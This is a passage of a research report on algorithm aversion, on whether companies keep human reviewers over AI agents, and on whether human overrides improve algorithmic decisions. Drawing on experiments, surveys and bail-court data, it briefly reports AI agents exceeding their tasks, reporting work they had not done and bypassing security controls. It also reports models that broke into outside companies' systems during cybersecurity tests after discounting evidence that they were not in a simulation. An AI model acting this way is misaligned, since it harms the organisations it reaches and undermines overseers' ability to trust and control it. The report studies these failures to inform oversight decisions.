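| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The range in the first row includes negative numbers, so people may mildly prefer a human in some settings even when both conditions hold. The second row, the only one whose range excludes zero, covers tasks where people want personal treatment and choose a human even though the AI seems more capable. This is close to the strict definition of algorithm aversion. The row is based on only 27 effect sizes from 14 samples, but it is the best support in this literature for the reluctance view.

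Qin and colleagues also found that people do not favour AI just because a task is analytical. On analytical, impersonal tasks, people still leaned towards the human (d = −0.20). Their preference seems to depend on whether they believe the machine is better at the job. MIT Sloan explains that coders rated AI's perceived capability and the need for personal treatment in each setting, so the ratings may not match what individual participants thought.

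People's beliefs about AI's capability may have changed since 2022, when the newest articles in the pool were published. Most people had not yet used a chatbot that could write working software. If people now see AI as more capable at more tasks, the two-condition account predicts that impersonal tasks, such as approving a coding agent's commands, will have moved from the bottom row of the table to the top row, where people prefer AI. Personal tasks, such as deciding whether an insurer should pay for a patient's treatment, would have moved only from one kind of aversion to another.

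### Attitudes and actions

Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger when the AI was a physical robot rather than software, when each participant saw only the AI or only the human, and when the study took place in a country with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. The most important finding for human oversight is that appreciation was stronger in what people said than in what they did. Removing a reviewer is an action, so attitude surveys probably overstate how willing people are to do it.

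The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis with a similar split. People who only evaluated advice showed no significant preference between human and AI sources, while people who had to decide whether to follow it generally preferred a human. For example, people rated health plans written by AI as highly as those written by humans, but were more likely to adopt a plan that a human recommended. The preference weakened when the decision felt distant or had little personal relevance.

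Logg's participants may have favoured the algorithm, even though they acted on its advice, because little in their own lives depended on a stranger's weight. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* relays a related suggestion that Logg and colleagues studied decisions about other people, while much of the research on aversion was about decisions people make for themselves.

These results may be compatible with the research Sunstein and Gaffe cite, in which real consequences reduced aversion. Paying people for accuracy in an experiment gives them a reason to pick the more accurate source, whatever they feel about it. Patients choosing a health plan aren't paid for accuracy, and they may also want somebody who seems to care. If errors show up in a company's accounts, its decision about a reviewer resembles the paid experiment; otherwise, it is more like choosing a health plan.

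### What people will give up for control

Some people reject an algorithm because they dislike having no say. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict high school students' scores on a maths test, with up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model, and all of them learned that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own, and 32% chose the model. In a second group, people who chose the model could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third, they could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount, and 73% chose it.

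People needed very little control over the model's forecasts to choose it more often. In an online version with 816 participants, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share was 71% when they could adjust each forecast, whether the limit was 10 percentiles or 5, and 68% when the limit was only 2. Most did not adjust the forecasts as much as they were allowed to. Those allowed 10 percentiles changed them by 5 on average.

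People want control over human forecasts as well as algorithmic ones. Dietvorst and colleagues report that people preferred to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. A principal who insists on a right to overrule an AI agent may want the same right over any subordinate.

People who refused the model earned less. In the final experiment of the Dietvorst series, people chose a method for their second round of forecasts. Those who relied on their own judgement missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, and those who used the model unchanged missed by 18.2. At ten cents for every five percentiles, the difference was worth roughly 13 cents out of a maximum bonus of 50. People who could adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles did about as well as those who used it unchanged, missing by 17.9, whereas people who could adjust it freely missed by 20.3. Because people picked their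 own methods, some of these differences may reflect the people rather than the methods. Still, allowing small, capped adjustments seems to have made people more willing to use the model, with almost no loss of accuracy.

These results pose a problem for the reluctance view. If a two-percentile adjustment satisfies people, their wish for control does not guarantee that anyone keeps enough power to catch a serious error. An engineer with a pause button, or an approver with three seconds per request, may feel they have enough control. A software company could also win over hesitant customers by offering an approval step that changes very little.

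Having some control also made people more willing to give it up. In the second round, 30% of participants who had previously been able to adjust the model chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not. Those who had made adjustments had also come to trust the model more than themselves. A company could similarly go from approving every action an agent takes to letting it act without approval. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the agent faced anything difficult while its actions still needed approval.

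*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) made people trade control against better results. In its first experiment, 211 people imagined investing part of their income through either a human expert or an algorithm. The expert or algorithm was described as earning either 3% or 21%. It either waited for the person to approve its recommendation or invested the money automatically, which removed the person from the loop.

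People marked their choice on a seven-point scale from definitely the expert to definitely the algorithm. Raising the algorithm's return from 3% to 21% moved the average 2.4 points towards the algorithm, while adding the right to final approval moved it 0.5 points. If preferences change evenly along the scale, that right was worth just under four percentage points of return. Overall, people showed no significant preference for the expert or the algorithm.

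Schaap and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real money, giving 210 people £1 each to invest. This time, having the final say over how the money was used had no detectable effect on which agent people preferred. Higher returns still had a large effect. But the two returns differed by only 18 pence, and people might guard their savings more carefully.

The results were different for dating. Another 210 people imagined that a human matchmaker or an algorithm would choose a date for them, with an accuracy of 75% or 95%. Giving them the final say over the algorithm's choice moved the average by 1.7 points, while the extra 20 percentage points of accuracy moved it by 1.3. People also slightly preferred the human overall. Unlike an investment return, which can be measured, the quality of a match can be judged only by the person on the date. Delegating the choice therefore means letting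 somebody else decide what counts as success, which may be why people wanted to make it themselves.

The same distinction exists inside companies. A manager can let an agent run tests without approval because a test either passes or fails. Letting the agent word an apology to a customer without approval is harder, and the manager may keep approving those messages even if the agent makes few identifiable errors.

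### Managers, workers and a hiring algorithm

Hiring involves both an employer who wants the better candidate and workers who want the job. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, recruited 744 people online as workers and 754 as managers. Workers completed two short tests and then a "job" that combined them. Managers first saw the full results of 20 workers. They were then shown 20 pairs of workers, with only each worker's test scores and gender, and decided who in each pair had done better at the job. They earned £2 if they were right about one randomly chosen pair. Afterwards, managers could choose to be paid for an algorithm's decisions instead of their own.

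The algorithm picked the better worker 67% of the time and the managers 56%. The average manager stood to gain about 22 pence by delegating, but only 34% did. The share was 50% among managers who had first learned how many of their own choices were correct. Showing managers the algorithm's formula made no significant difference: 32% of them delegated.

Dargnies and colleagues attribute the reluctance to overconfidence, and the more managers overrated themselves, the less they delegated. But overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation. On average, managers believed they had made 11.5 correct choices out of 20, close to the true figure of 11.2 and only slightly above the 10 expected from guessing. Even managers who had estimated their own score exactly were about 13 percentage points more likely to delegate after seeing their actual score.

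Lack of information may explain part of the refusal. Managers knew that the algorithm had learned from at least 200 workers, but nobody told them how often it was right. The formula described how the algorithm worked but not how accurate it was. Explanation, one of Sunstein and Gaffe's remedies for aversion, did not help here. Managers changed their minds when they saw a record of their own performance. A company that never measures what its reviewers catch leaves its managers in the same position as the managers who saw no score.

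Workers faced a different choice, because they were the ones being judged. When asked whether a manager or the algorithm should decide between them and a rival, 47% chose the algorithm. The share was 59% when the algorithm did not use gender. Workers who were confident in their own performance chose the algorithm more often, as did workers who thought it favoured their own gender more than managers did.

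### Self-interest and blame

A principal who suspects that an employee is serving their own interests might prefer an algorithm, which has no interests of its own. Dargnies and colleagues cite an experiment by Chugunova and Luhan in which over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for deciding how to redistribute money, although they judged the human's decisions more favourably. One explanation is that people worry more about a biased stranger dividing their money than about a rigid rule doing so.

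The hiring experiment shows that workers have a reason to prefer the machine if they expect a human to be biased against them, and a reason to avoid it if they expect favours. A reviewer's separate interests can also protect other people. At U.S. Bank, two subordinates objected to the caps on money-laundering alerts. Software would have applied the caps without any such objection, which some principals may see as an advantage.

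Fear of blame could also lead a principal to choose the machine. Dargnies and colleagues cite research in which people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a study in which people judged human decision-makers more harshly after being prompted to think about AI making the decision. If that holds widely, a public body that keeps humans in charge could face more criticism because an AI alternative exists.

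But a human reviewer is useful to a principal who wants somebody else to take the blame, a role known as the "moral crumple zone". Such a principal has a reason to keep the reviewer's signature but little reason to pay for careful work, so fear of blame might preserve the reviewer's job without preserving real oversight. How often principals keep reviewers for this reason is unknown, and the hiring and investment experiments don't show it because nobody in them had to answer to the public for a bad decision.

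### Removing somebody else's check

Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024), in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, argue that researchers lack a shared understanding of what they are measuring. They sort studies by whether people are evaluating algorithms, human advisers, their own judgement or some combination. Sorting the experiments in this way removes much of the apparent conflict:

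| The choice people faced | Experiment | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm or another participant's estimate | Logg and colleagues | 88% |
| Algorithm or own estimate | Logg and colleagues | 66% |
| Algorithm with a known average error, or own forecasts | Dietvorst and colleagues | 32% |
| The same algorithm with limited adjustments, or own forecasts | Dietvorst and colleagues | 73% to 76% |
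| Algorithm or own hiring decisions | Dargnies and colleagues | 34% |
| Algorithm or a manager to judge one's own work | Dargnies and colleagues | 47% |

This table does not cover a manager's decision to remove a reviewer, where the company already uses the algorithm and the manager decides whether to keep paying someone to check it. The closest match is the first row, where the great majority of people chose the algorithm over another participant's judgement. The match is rough because the other participant was an anonymous amateur, while a reviewer may be a trained colleague whom the manager knows and respects.

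Human judgement was also free in the experiments. In Dietvorst's final experiment, participants most often chose to combine the model with their own adjustments, which cost them nothing. A company pays k for every action that a reviewer checks. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a study of consumers' attitudes to algorithmic decisions, found that people often preferred an algorithm, and that the relative costs and benefits of the algorithm and the human influenced them even more than relative accuracy. If managers are similar, they may remove a reviewer to save money before finding out what the reviewer catches.

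Managers are also further from the consequences. The preference for humans is strongest among people who must act on advice about their own lives, whereas an insurance executive who sets the time allowed for each claim is making a decision about other people's care. Studies that find strong aversion to algorithms among patients are therefore weak evidence of whether insurers will keep doctors in place, unless patients can give insurers a reason to act on that preference.

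A manager who wants to keep control may still remove the reviewer, because the manager can set the agent's limits, change its instructions and switch it off without one. Dietvorst's participants were content with much less control than that. Removing the reviewer may even increase the manager's control, because a reviewer can refuse something the manager wants done.

The reluctance view fits better where the principal and the reviewer are the same person. To remove oversight, an engineer who approves a coding agent's commands has to give up their own check, as participants did in the rows of the table where fewer people chose the algorithm. But those participants had to produce a forecast or a hiring decision themselves, which some may have enjoyed or taken pride in. An engineer has less reason to feel that way about approving the two-hundredth command of the day.

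People in all of these experiments also had to choose, whereas many principals never make a choice. *Worse Than Human?* found that people tended to stay with whichever decision-maker was the default. Engineers whose software starts in auto mode may therefore leave it on, whether they prefer humans or algorithms.

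## How people react when a system or a reviewer fails

A failure can make a principal reconsider a default that nobody had questioned. In experiments, people who watch an algorithm make mistakes become less willing to rely on it, even when a human makes larger mistakes, which supports the reluctance view. But among people and companies that already use AI agents, those who have experienced failures are often more willing to delegate than those who have not. There is very little evidence about what principals do when a reviewer makes the mistake.

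### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people staked a bonus on the predictions of either a statistical model or a human. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read the applications of real past students and predicted each student's later success as a percentile of the class. The model predicted the same outcome from the same data.

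Before the bet, the experiment randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students next to the true results. Another made its own forecasts and saw how they turned out. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten new students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. The choice applied to all ten students.

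The model's predictions were off by 22.1 percentiles on average, while the participants' were off by 26.6, and relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 instead of $1.38. Yet people who had watched the model perform were much less likely to choose it, while people who had seen only their own mistakes were not significantly less likely to choose their own predictions.

Three of the other experiments used the same four groups. In one, people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. In two, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were about twice as large as the model's. The last column of the table shows how much less often people who had seen both forecasters chose the model than people who had not seen it.

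| Task and human alternative | People | Model's average error | Human's average error | Fall in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own forecasts | 361 | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | about 41 points |
| Students, another participant's forecasts | 354 | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | about 24 points |
| Airline passengers, own forecasts | 410 | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks | about 13 points |
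| Airline passengers, own forecasts (repeat) | 1,036 | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks | about 16 points |

The falls are estimates calculated from the published chi-squared tests, on the assumption that about half of the people in each comparison chose the model. A more uneven split would make the falls slightly smaller.

Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who saw both forecasters (82%) saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it forecast, although the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline experiment. The drop in choosing the model was smallest in the airline task, where the model had its largest advantage, so a big enough advantage may outweigh the aversion. But the airline task also differed in other ways, as its participants worked online and bet on a single forecast.

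In the remaining experiment, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and Dietvorst and colleagues varied how participants could earn the bonus. Participants were least likely to choose the model when a forecast within 20 percentiles was enough to earn it. The easier target raised their confidence in themselves and left their confidence in the model unchanged. A company that tolerates large errors might likewise see little reason to give a task to software.

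The larger airline experiment directly replicated the smaller one. Dietvorst and colleagues ran it because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. Logg and colleagues cite conflicting results from other researchers. A 2002 paper also found people turning to human judgement after seeing an algorithm err. But in a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, people who judged arguments about logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" rather than a human, even after seeing the system make a mistake. The kind of advice may explain the difference, because people can judge an argument on its merits but can judge a bare forecast only by the forecaster's record.

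### Beliefs and bets

The participants' stated beliefs only partly support the conclusion that they overcorrected. In the first experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. Judging by its average bonus, it did so about 18% of the time. People who had watched the model gave an estimate of 28%, which was closer to the truth but still too high. Participants also overestimated their own accuracy. Seeing their own errors reduced that estimate from 37% to 27%, but the true figure was about 14%.

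The larger airline experiment looks more like overcorrection. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to miss by 5.1 ranks on average. Those who had seen both forecasters put the model's average error at 6.5, even though they had seen it miss by only 4.4. In the smaller airline experiment, the corresponding estimate fell from 7.5 to 6.1, but the difference was not significant. The evidence of overcorrection in beliefs is therefore mixed.

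The bets provide better evidence of this. In the larger airline experiment, among people who expected the model to make more perfect forecasts than they would, 63% of those who had not watched it chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. People who had not watched the model usually trusted it more than the human, and watching it removed that difference. Because most people who were equally confident in both chose the human, a modest loss of confidence was enough to change the choice. A company that is almost indifferent between an agent and an employee could similarly drop the agent after a failure from which it learned very little.

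Participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which is one plausible reason to forgive a human. If an employee learns from an error, the error is a poor guide to how they will do next time. But participants received no feedback during the paid rounds, so they had no way to improve. The argument is also weaker for AI agents than for a fixed formula, since a developer can correct an agent's mistake in every copy.

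### A benchmark for overcorrection

A principal can judge whether a reaction is too strong by treating past experience as a count of successes and failures. Suppose a company's experience with an agent amounts to 98 successes and 2 failures. Statisticians write the resulting belief about the agent's success rate as Beta(98, 2), which has an expected value of 98 ÷ 100, or 98%. Each new success adds one to the first number, and each new failure to the second.

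The agent then fails 3 of its next 10 tasks. The belief becomes Beta(105, 5), and the expected success rate falls to 105 ÷ 110, or about 95.5%. If the agent's mistakes and the human's do equal harm, the company overcorrects if it now gives the work to a human who is right 93% of the time. The agent would have to fail 6 of the 10 tasks for its expected success rate to drop below the human's, to 92.7%.

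Whether the company should switch depends on how much experience it had. If it expected 98% success based on only ten earlier tasks, the same three failures would reduce its estimate to 84%, and it should switch. Abandoning an agent after a bad week may therefore be reasonable if that week was the agent's first, but probably isn't if it followed a good year.

Replacing the agent is also a separate decision from adding a reviewer. In the example, the expected failure rate rises from 2% to about 4.5%. In the earlier decision rule, this more than doubles p, the share of harmful actions, and so more than doubles the loss that a reviewer prevents. The company might therefore be right to start checking the agent's work but wrong to stop using it. Participants in the 2015 experiments could not choose to add a reviewer, because they had to rely entirely on one forecaster.

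*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people with a benchmark of this kind. In the study, 240 people used a simulated AI with a fixed accuracy on each of three tasks: grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Each time, they decided whether to accept its answer or act on their own. Participants changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as fast as the benchmark. In the company example, a principal who updated at half speed would still expect about 96.7% success after the three failures.

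Slow updating is the opposite of overcorrection, but it is consistent with the bets people made in the 2015 experiments. When two options seem nearly equal, even a small change in belief can change which one a person picks. The experiments also gave people different evidence, and participants in the Biswas study judged an AI whose accuracy varied widely between tasks.

People can also overcorrect by generalizing too widely from a failure. Biswas and colleagues found that people carried beliefs from one task to the next, so someone whose estimate was 10 points lower at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points lower. They also describe research by Richardson and others in which one poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. A company may be right to stop using a billing agent after a run of errors, but it would need another reason to stop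 using its coding agent. Some carry-over is sensible if the same underlying model does both jobs, because it may have the same weakness in both.

### When one failure justifies a larger change

The benchmark assumes that tasks fail independently and with equal probability, which is often untrue of AI agents. If an agent deletes the wrong files whenever a folder's name contains a space, every copy of it will do the same. An engineer who has traced one failure to this cause would be reckless to wait for nine more results. An employer learns much less about other accountants from one tired accountant's mistake. People may therefore have good reason to react more strongly to a machine's error than to a human's.

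A failure can also reveal that conditions have changed. Return to the company that expects 98% success and sees 3 failures in 10 tasks. If nothing has changed, the chance of exactly that result is only 0.2%. Now suppose that the company had allowed a 1% chance that a recent software update had reduced the success rate to 60%. Three failures in ten would then have been unsurprising, with a probability of about 21%. Bayes' rule combines these figures:

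chance of a change = (0.01 × 0.215) ÷ (0.01 × 0.215 + 0.99 × 0.002) ≈ 52%

There is now a 52% chance that the success rate is 60% and a 48% chance that it is 95.5%, so the expected success rate is about 77%. A suspicion of only 1% is enough to reverse the conclusion drawn from the benchmark, and the company should give the work to the human until somebody finds out what happened.

The same suspicion makes almost no difference after a single failure in ten tasks. The chance of a change falls to about 0.3%, and the expected success rate stays at 97%. So a principal should take a cluster of failures much more seriously than their number alone would justify, but should still respond only slightly to an isolated failure with no known cause.

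This argument does not justify the choices of the participants in the 2015 experiments, because they were betting on a fixed model and the experimenters drew the students and states at random, so the conditions stayed the same. The argument also supports a precise remedy when the cause of a failure is known. For example, the company with the file-deleting agent can block deletions in the affected folders until the developer fixes the bug. Requiring approval for every command would take far more work and might not catch the next bad deletion.

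### The hot stove effect

Overcorrection often persists because people who stop using an option after a bad result get no further evidence about it, so they cannot discover that they were unlucky. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March explained this problem in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on one again, but will never sit on a cold one either.

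Suppose 1,000 companies each try an agent that succeeds at 95% of tasks, while their employees succeed at 93%. Each company gives the agent ten tasks and drops it if it fails two or more. By chance, about 86 companies will drop the agent even though it succeeds more often than their employees. Those companies will see no more of its work, so their opinion of it will not improve.

Now suppose the agent succeeds only 85% of the time. About 544 companies will see at most one failure in ten and mistakenly keep it. Most of them will eventually notice their mistake as the agent keeps failing. Over time, companies correct the mistake of keeping a bad agent more often than the mistake of dropping a good one. Even principals with no prejudice against software could end up using too little of it, so a shortage of delegation does not prove the reluctance view's claim about distrust.

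A company can avoid the trap by continuing to collect evidence after it withdraws the agent's authority. For example, the agent can propose an action while an employee decides independently, and the company can compare the two later. The company can also retest the agent whenever the developer releases a new version. Frequent releases make the old evidence less relevant, which gives even a company that the agent has failed a reason to try again. Both remedies cost money, and a manager who has just dealt with a public failure may not want to pay for more trials of the agent that caused it.

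### Users who have experienced failures

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 73 experienced users, having seen an agent fail was associated with greater willingness to delegate, the opposite of what the experiments suggest. The researchers first compiled a list of 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts, such as an agent exceeding its task or reporting work that it had not done. Each participant then read descriptions of five of these failures, each with an example scenario. For each one, they said whether it had ever happened to them and how serious it was, and rated on a five-point scale how willing they would be to delegate afterwards.

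The participants gave 365 ratings, 187 of them for failures they had experienced themselves. People who had experienced a failure were 0.87 points more willing to delegate than people who found it plausible but had not experienced it. Those who had experienced it also rated it as 0.60 points less serious and 0.48 points easier to notice.

Mittal and colleagues connect this to earlier research on risky choices, which found that people give more weight to a risk they read about than to one they learn about from experience. An engineer who has undone an agent's unwanted edits knows that the job takes a few minutes, while an executive who has only read about such an incident may imagine something worse. If that difference is common in companies, the person who sets the policy will react more strongly to an incident than the person who does the work.

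Experience may not have caused the greater willingness. The study recruited people who already used agents often, which excluded anyone who had given them up after a disaster. The failures people remembered may also have been milder than the ones they read about. Heavier users will have met more failures, but the analysis adjusted for differences between participants, so enthusiasm alone is unlikely to explain the whole result. The 2015 experiments are better evidence of cause and effect because they assigned people to see errors at random, but they involved a forecasting formula that participants had not chosen and could not correct.

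Some failures did deter people. After an agent bypassed a security control, average willingness to delegate again was 2.14 out of 5, much lower than after other failures. Users also expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice, so experience could mislead them. An engineer may see and fix dozens of small errors, become comfortable with the agent, and never learn that it has switched off a safeguard.

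Participants also described what they would do after each failure. The most common long-term response was to change the agent's instructions, at 36% of the proposed measures. People who had experienced the failure leaned towards better instructions and more checking by hand, while people who only imagined it were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond its task, discarded the changes and redid the work, then began to read every change before saving it instead of trusting the agent's summary. This participant was still somewhat likely to delegate again. This is close to what the relocation view predicts, since the user kept delegating but moved the check to the finished work.

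### Companies after a failure

Company surveys are less consistent. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks organisations whether they let AI agents change live systems based on automated tests, without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share of organisations with autonomous agents that allowed this or were building towards it fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Over the same month, the share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

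The 19-point change is too large to dismiss as ordinary sampling error, since it would be about three standard errors if both surveys had drawn about 100 companies at random. But the surveys used separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. More of the August respondents made the final decision on buying AI, though Plumb found that support also fell among these final decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

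Other results suggest that the two groups of companies were different. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt a tool that quickly, so part of the jump probably reflects who answered. July also looks unusual compared with June, when about two-thirds of the 157 companies in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. If the June question had the same base, the fall from June to August was about 11 points, which is less than two standard errors. Companies may have become more cautious over the summer, but by much less than the July and August figures imply.

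Companies' spending plans changed less than their stated policies. In July, 31% named human review as the reliability investment that would grow most over the next year, and 30% did in August. A company that promises to keep human approval without paying for more of it may give its existing reviewers more work.

The cause of the change is unknown. One possible trigger is a series of incidents in which AI models entered outside organisations' systems. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. CNN reported a similar case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked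 another company during testing*), and the Indian Express reported another in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

The earliest disclosures could have influenced people who answered VentureBeat's August survey, but the September ones came too late, as did a 12 September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. The survey did not include a question about whether any incident had changed respondents' minds.

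The incidents justify a stronger response than their number would suggest. Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Any copy of those models might do the same in a similar test, so a handful of cases is enough reason to isolate such tests properly. The cases are weaker evidence about an agent that updates a shop's website, because that agent has no reason to think it is in a simulation.

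VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* covers the July survey, in which just under half of the companies had seen an agent pass internal tests and then fail a customer. These companies were moving faster than others towards letting agents act without human review, even though they trusted automated tests less. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the same survey, treats this as a sign that companies rely on automated tests and remove human checks despite repeated failures. It does not explain where the 85% in its headline comes from.

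A simpler explanation is that companies that use many agents have more chances to suffer a failure and more to gain from removing approvals. Heavy use could therefore cause both the failures and the faster removal of human oversight, even if each failure made a company slightly more careful. Only a survey that followed the same companies before and after a failure could separate these effects.

Many companies do withdraw a particular agent when it fails. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports a global survey in which 74% of enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deploying it. This figure does not measure aversion, because a rollback may be a temporary repair. A company could also reasonably withdraw one agent while giving another more freedom.

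### When the reviewer fails

A human reviewer's mistake could also lead a principal to remove the reviewer. A manager who learns that an engineer approved a disastrous command might conclude that approvals are useless and let the agent run without them. On the reluctance view, this will be rare because people forgive human errors more readily than a machine's.

The 2015 experiments give some support to that prediction. Seeing a human's errors did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose the human. It also did not significantly reduce confidence in the human in three of the four experiments that tested this, but in those three, people were judging themselves. In the fourth, they judged another participant, and confidence fell nearly as much for that person as for the model: from 3.11 to 2.79 on a five-point scale among those who saw the person's forecasts, and from 3.30 to 2.86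 among those who saw the model's.

A manager who judges an employee's work is in a situation more like the one in the fourth experiment. The double standard may therefore give less protection to a reviewer whom a manager can replace than to an engineer who reviews their own agent. The University of Exeter found that thinking about AI as an alternative makes people more critical of human decision-makers. If that extends to reviewers, it may weaken their protection further.

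Managers also see a biased record of a reviewer's work, because a missed harmful action causes damage that draws attention, while a stopped one causes none and often goes unrecorded. In the earlier coding example, an engineer who caught half of the harmful commands was worth keeping, and one who caught a fifth was not. If a manager thinks an engineer is equally likely to be either kind and then learns of one miss, the chance that the engineer is the poor reviewer rises only from 50% to 62%.

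After four misses, the chance reaches 87%, and the manager may feel sure enough to act. But if the engineer also caught four harmful commands over the same period, and the manager counted them, the chance would be only 14%. A record of accidents leaves out these catches, so it can make a valuable engineer look useless. A complete record would take time to build because harmful commands are rare. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and the engineer reviews 200 a day, the engineer will see a harmful one about every five working days.

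The hot stove effect applies here too, because once the manager removes the reviewer, nobody learns what the reviewer would have caught. Later harm might reveal the mistake, but only if someone notices the harm and asks whether a human would have prevented it. If the agent happens to do well for a few months, the manager may take this as proof that the reviewer was unnecessary, though even a good reviewer would have had little to catch in that time.

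There is very little direct evidence on this choice. Participants in the 2015 experiments chose a forecaster, and none decided whether to keep a person who checked a machine's work. VentureBeat's surveys covered failures that automated tests had missed, so they show little about how companies treat a human reviewer who misses something.

In a real organisation, a harmful action that passes review is a failure by both the agent and the reviewer, and the principal has to decide which of them to trust less. Researchers could study this decision by showing managers the same accident, at the same cost, and varying only whether a person or a program approved the action. They could then ask each manager how much to spend on human review next year.

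## Whether human reviewers improve an algorithm's decisions

Few organisations have a complete record of what a reviewer caught and missed, which would show whether the reviewer is worth keeping. Researchers have instead compared the results of overrides, in which a reviewer replaces the system's choice with another, with what the algorithm would have achieved alone. In most of these studies, overrides made results worse on average, as the accuracy view predicts. But some reviewers beat the algorithm, and some kinds of override were profitable while others lost money.

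### The missing outcomes

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial, but a judge overrules it and orders detention. The override was a mistake if the defendant would have returned to court without trouble, but nobody will ever know, because the defendant wasn't released. Similarly, a bank never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, and an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

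Leaving detained defendants out of the comparison would bias it. If judges tend to detain riskier people, the defendants they release are safer than detained defendants with the same risk score, so an algorithm tested only on released defendants looks better than it is.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw each defendant's risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. They overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. Assuming first that every detained defendant would have behaved well if released, and then that every one would have behaved badly, would have shown only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

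The court's rota made a better estimate possible. Among defendants arrested at the same time and place, it matched judges to cases more or less at random, so each judge faced a similar mix of people. Lenient judges therefore reveal what happens when a court releases people whom stricter colleagues would have detained. The method has three steps:

1. Take all defendants with risk scores below some cut-off. For each judge, plot the share of this group that the judge released against the share of those released who missed court or faced a new arrest.
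2. Extend the line through these points to a release rate of 100%. Its value there estimates how much misconduct would follow if the court released the whole group. For all defendants together, the estimate was 14.7%.
3. Repeat this for other cut-offs to find the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate, then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The last step separates skill from leniency. A judge who releases 95% of defendants may predict just as well as one who releases 75%, but be more willing to take risks. The measure is therefore

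difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

If the difference is positive, the algorithm would have released the same number of people with less misconduct.

### Most judges did worse, and a few did better

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 points, and the other 10% beat it. On average, the judges raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the standard error is 14 points.

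The misconduct rate among the defendants the judges released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. Releasing everyone would apparently have lowered the rate. It would still have increased total misconduct, from 13.2 to about 14.7 cases per 100 defendants, because the judges released only 83% of them.

Concerns other than the overall misconduct rate do not seem to explain the judges' results. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only new violent offences, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The more accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike, so the less accurate judges were not simply giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

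The better and weaker judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked alike in the algorithm's data. They differed in how they used other information. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the algorithm's data alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so their extra information helped. The weaker judges did worse than their model. They put too much weight on poor signals, such as an out-of-state address, and too little on warnings that predicted misconduct.

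The weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After they heard a case in which a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, the extra people detained were mainly low-risk defendants, and misconduct did not detectably drop.

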